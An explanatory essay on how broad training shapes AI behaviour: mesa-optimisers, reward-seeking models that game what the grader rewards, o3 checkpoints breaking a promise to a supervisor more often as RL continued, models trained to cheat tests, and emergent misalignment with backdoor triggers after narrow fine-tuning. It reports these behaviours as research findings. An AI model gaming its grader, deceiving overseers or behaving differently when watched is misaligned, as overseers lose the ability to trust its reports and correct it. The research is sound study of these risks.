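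*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes one way general-purpose learning could go wrong. Training searches for weights that score well, and the resulting model may itself search through possible actions for those that best serve some objective. The paper calls such a model a *mesa-optimiser*. Its objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on, because any objective that leads to the same actions during training earns the same score.

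"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that varied training makes a model more likely to learn a general search procedure that works out a response on the spot. In a narrow environment, training can tune a good response to each situation. Over a wide range of environments, the same amount of tuning is spread thinly across many situations, and learning a general search procedure becomes more efficient.

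Højmark and colleagues mention a simple example of the mismatch, though not of a mesa-optimiser. Developers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run right. The agent kept running right when researchers moved the coin. It had practised only one kind of game, so narrow training does not prevent the problem. But narrow training makes the problem easier to catch, since a game has few features to vary and someone will probably think of moving the coin.

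Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could lower the risk by restricting tasks and building many separate services instead of one general system. K. Eric Drexler had developed this idea at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he argues that general intelligence doesn't have to sit in one agent. In his account, an automated research and development process can produce new services as people need them, such as one that translates and another that designs circuits. Each service has a bounded task, budget and running time, and the collection can learn to do anything. Overseers would then have a stated purpose for each part, which they lack with a general model.

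Testing each service separately would not be enough, because services interact. A hundred services form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. But people can record and inspect what one service passes to another, which is much easier than working out how two skills combine inside a single network.

The main objection to Drexler is that general systems may outcompete separate services. Ngo points to jobs such as running a company, where decisions take years to show results and no one could collect enough examples to train a system on the task directly. The system would have to learn the necessary skills from other tasks. The evidence since then mostly favours this objection. Anthropic says Opus 5 improved at security without deliberate training on it. A developer that built only separate services would have had to train one for security to get the same improvement.

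Developers have kept part of Drexler's proposal by putting general models into bounded roles, with limited tools, permissions and token budgets. These restrictions limit what a model can do in that role but don't remove its latent capabilities, so anyone who bypasses the restrictions or obtains the weights can use all of them. A service trained only to translate would have no other capabilities to expose.

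Any system that learns generalises in ways its developers did not direct. Breadth makes this problem worse, because more of what the system does lies outside what its developers trained and checked. How much worse depends on how closely the model's behaviour on new tasks resembles its behaviour on old ones, and testers can measure that only for new tasks they have thought of.

### Strategies that work everywhere

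Varied training may also influence which strategies a model learns. A strategy that works in every environment is reinforced more often than a trick that works in only one. One such strategy is to work out what the grader will reward and do that. Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one trying to do what the developer wants.

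*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses why traits like this spread. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, wrote it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

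The reasoning resembles population genetics. RL makes high-scoring attempts more likely, so a trait spreads if it is more common among those attempts than among the rest. Biologists describe selection of this kind with the Price equation, which in its simplest form is

change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z) / average of w

Here z measures the trait in each attempt, w is the factor by which training multiplies that attempt's weight, and Cov is their covariance. Suppose 20% of attempts include reasoning about the grader, and training multiplies their weight by 1.5 while leaving the other weights unchanged. The share of attempts that include such reasoning then rises to 27%.

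Training can change a trait that the reward doesn't measure. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a simple artificial policy whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. A trait that correlated with quality became more common, and one with a negative correlation became rarer. A trait that none of the available actions displayed could not change.

How fast a trait spreads also depends on how common it is to begin with. The developers of a model called Beam found that the prevalence of a behaviour before RL helps predict its prevalence afterwards, but that RL can change it dramatically. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), they got better predictions by combining the starting prevalence with the behaviour's advantage under the reward. Their formula is for GRPO, a form of RL that compares each attempt with others at the same prompt.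 It implies that the pressure on a behaviour is proportional to

π · (1 − π) · g

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour and g is how much better those attempts score than the others.

If g stays constant, a behaviour that rises from 0.1% to 90% spends about 88% of that time getting from 0.1% to 1%, and less than 3% getting from 10% to 90%. A tester who looked only at early checkpoints would see almost none of the behaviour and might conclude that it was not a concern. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes similar rich-get-richer dynamics, in which what a model already does before RL gains a growing lead.

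A made-up example shows why variety could matter when compute is fixed. A developer has a fixed amount of training to divide evenly among environments, however many there are. Practising a local trick helps only in the environment where the model practises it, while practising a general strategy in one environment also helps 20% as much in each of the others.

| Number of environments | Effective practice per environment, local trick | Effective practice per environment, general strategy | Ratio |
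|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 1% | 20.8% | 21 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 20.1% | 201 |

With one environment, the general strategy has no advantage. With a thousand, it gets about 200 times as much practice as any local trick.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, reaches a related conclusion with a model in which training continues until performance levels off, instead of stopping at a fixed amount of compute. Each attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, and each approach has its own skill level, which grows with practice. In a single environment, reward-seeking can become dominant if it works better from the start or improves much faster. Adding environments favors reward-seeking if it works better on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as local skills do. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments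 it needs to become dominant.

Those conditions may not hold. The essay's author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at a task in one way doesn't help with the other. One commenter suggested that motives tied to a particular context may lead a model to good strategies faster than thoughts about reward do. Another pointed out that reward-seeking might depend on the local skills it is supposed to replace, in which case training would do little to favour it. The same commenter noted that arithmetic is also useful almost everywhere but is not reward-seeking. Varied training could therefore mostly favour harmless general skills, and the theory can't predict the proportion of these to reward-seeking.

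### Measuring reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI found a way to distinguish a reward-seeker from a model that follows its users or developer. They change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes.

They fine-tune one copy of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. These imply, for example, that the grader prefers one way of building a list in Python, a comprehension, while users prefer another, a for-loop. A second copy reads documents that imply the opposite. The measure is the difference between two rates:

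rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops − rate of comprehensions when users prefer them and the grader prefers loops

A positive difference means that the model favors the style the grader prefers. The style itself is unimportant, so the model has little reason to choose one except that someone prefers it.

The documents have to give the two parties opposing preferences. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and models assumed that the others would share it. For example, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favours comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and started using comprehensions. With opposing preferences, the method mostly identified whom each model organism was trying to please. It did worst with the organism trained to please users, which slightly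 favoured the grader's preference on three of four sets of tasks. The original model had already leaned towards the grader.

The researchers then tested four checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uneven on the other two. The checkpoints' preferences between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little.

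Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then complete its task by breaking the promise. Some copies had learned from documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
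|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it didn't. In a second task, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports, this belief also made a much larger difference to the late checkpoint's honesty than to the early one's. A developer who tested only under conditions that seemed to reward honesty would have concluded that the late checkpoint was better behaved.

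This is good evidence that reward-seeking grew during the o3 run, but it doesn't test the prediction about variety. The later checkpoints had more RL, and Højmark and colleagues did not compare them with a model that had the same amount of RL on fewer kinds of task. Another of their results suggests that narrow training can be enough to increase reward-seeking. Outside researchers had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b specifically to cheat on its tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, it shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

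The effect may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find it. Olmo 3 may have had too little RL, or the result may depend on details of how OpenAI trained o3.

If varied training favours reward-seeking, more of the usual tests would not solve the problem, because a reward-seeker does well on any test whose grading it can guess. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. Reward-seeking is the best candidate for a difficulty inherent in broad training. Even so, Højmark and colleagues show that testers who can fine-tune a model can detect what they would miss by only watching it. This still depends on the model believing the documents it is fine-tuned on and remembering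 them at the right moment, which it often failed to do on some tasks.

Apollo Research now puts the study of how training shapes behaviour ahead of evaluations, because evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do" (*Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026).

### Open-endedness, novelty and control

Developers use open-ended training because they want results they could not have planned. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, describe a tension between control and creativity. Constraints strict enough to exclude every bad outcome may also exclude the discoveries that made the search worth running. Sheth and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* that open-ended systems are hard to predict and to keep aligned because they continually generate new behaviour, so an assurance about today's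 system may not apply to next month's.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) make the case for the other side in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They argue that a system can't get far beyond human knowledge unless it keeps producing things that are new to people. They define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer who watches a system produce a series of artefacts, such as designs, proofs or strategies. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artefact number T after studying the first t. The series is open-ended if it is both

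- *novel*: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T);
- *learnable*: for any t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

In other words, an observer who stops studying finds the system more and more surprising, while one who continues gets better at predicting it.

The first condition means that any fixed set of tests inevitably goes out of date, because what the observer knew when writing them predicts later behaviour less and less well. The second condition is more encouraging, since it excludes systems that people could never come to understand. People who watched the hide-and-seek agents had not expected them to ride boxes, but they could figure out how the trick worked once they saw it.

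Much depends on how quickly the system produces new skills compared with how quickly testers can understand them. If a system produces one important new skill a day and testers need two days to understand each, half of the skills from the first 100 days will still be waiting at the end of them. Hiring more testers would fix this until the system's output grows faster than the developer can hire. The developer can also slow the system down, which reduces the novelty that Hughes and colleagues value but doesn't require predicting what the new skills will be.

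Open-endedness and breadth are also separate properties. Hughes and colleagues count DeepMind's AlphaGo as open-ended, although it could only play the board game Go. Its moves surprised expert players, who then learned from them. But AlphaGo could only surprise them with Go moves, and a language model with tools has no equivalent limit unless someone builds one.

### Narrow training with broad effects

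All these arguments assume that developers can tell broad training from narrow training. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on this in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of a single task, in which the assistant answers coding requests with code that has security flaws and doesn't mention them. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as they expected. But when they asked it about unrelated subjects, it sometimes gave malicious advice or declared that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

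The flawed code was not enough to cause this. Models trained on the same insecure code did not become broadly misaligned when the user in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class. The misaligned model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would secretly give a user bad code, and applied it elsewhere. In another version of the experiment, the misalignment appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have seen an ordinary model.

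In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated the source of the broad effect. They varied the learning schedule in search of a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. The model's internal activity as it read the evaluation questions before the narrow training helped predict how badly it would answer each one afterwards. What a model learned earlier therefore affects how narrow training changes its behavior elsewhere, and a developer may be able to predict some of the damage.

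A small program trained from scratch to write insecure code would not have produced statements about enslaving humans. GPT-4o could change in this way because its pretraining had covered malicious characters as well as code. A model can therefore be hard to oversee because its pretraining was broad, even if all its later training is narrow. A company that fine-tunes a general model for customer service can't treat the result as a specialised system, and needs to check its behaviour on unrelated subjects too.

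The same tendency could make general models easier to correct. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes an OpenAI study that used RL on realistic scenarios to encourage traits such as truthfulness, and improved results on several alignment benchmarks. Samyani and Jozdien replicated the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, which also became harder to corrupt by asking it to play a bad character. They found a much weaker effect on other models, and suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

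A developer with a collection of specialised systems would have to make each such correction separately, although a mistake in one system would not affect the others. In a general model, a correction can carry over to tasks that the developer never trained it on, but the developer must think of those tasks and test the model on them to find out whether it has.
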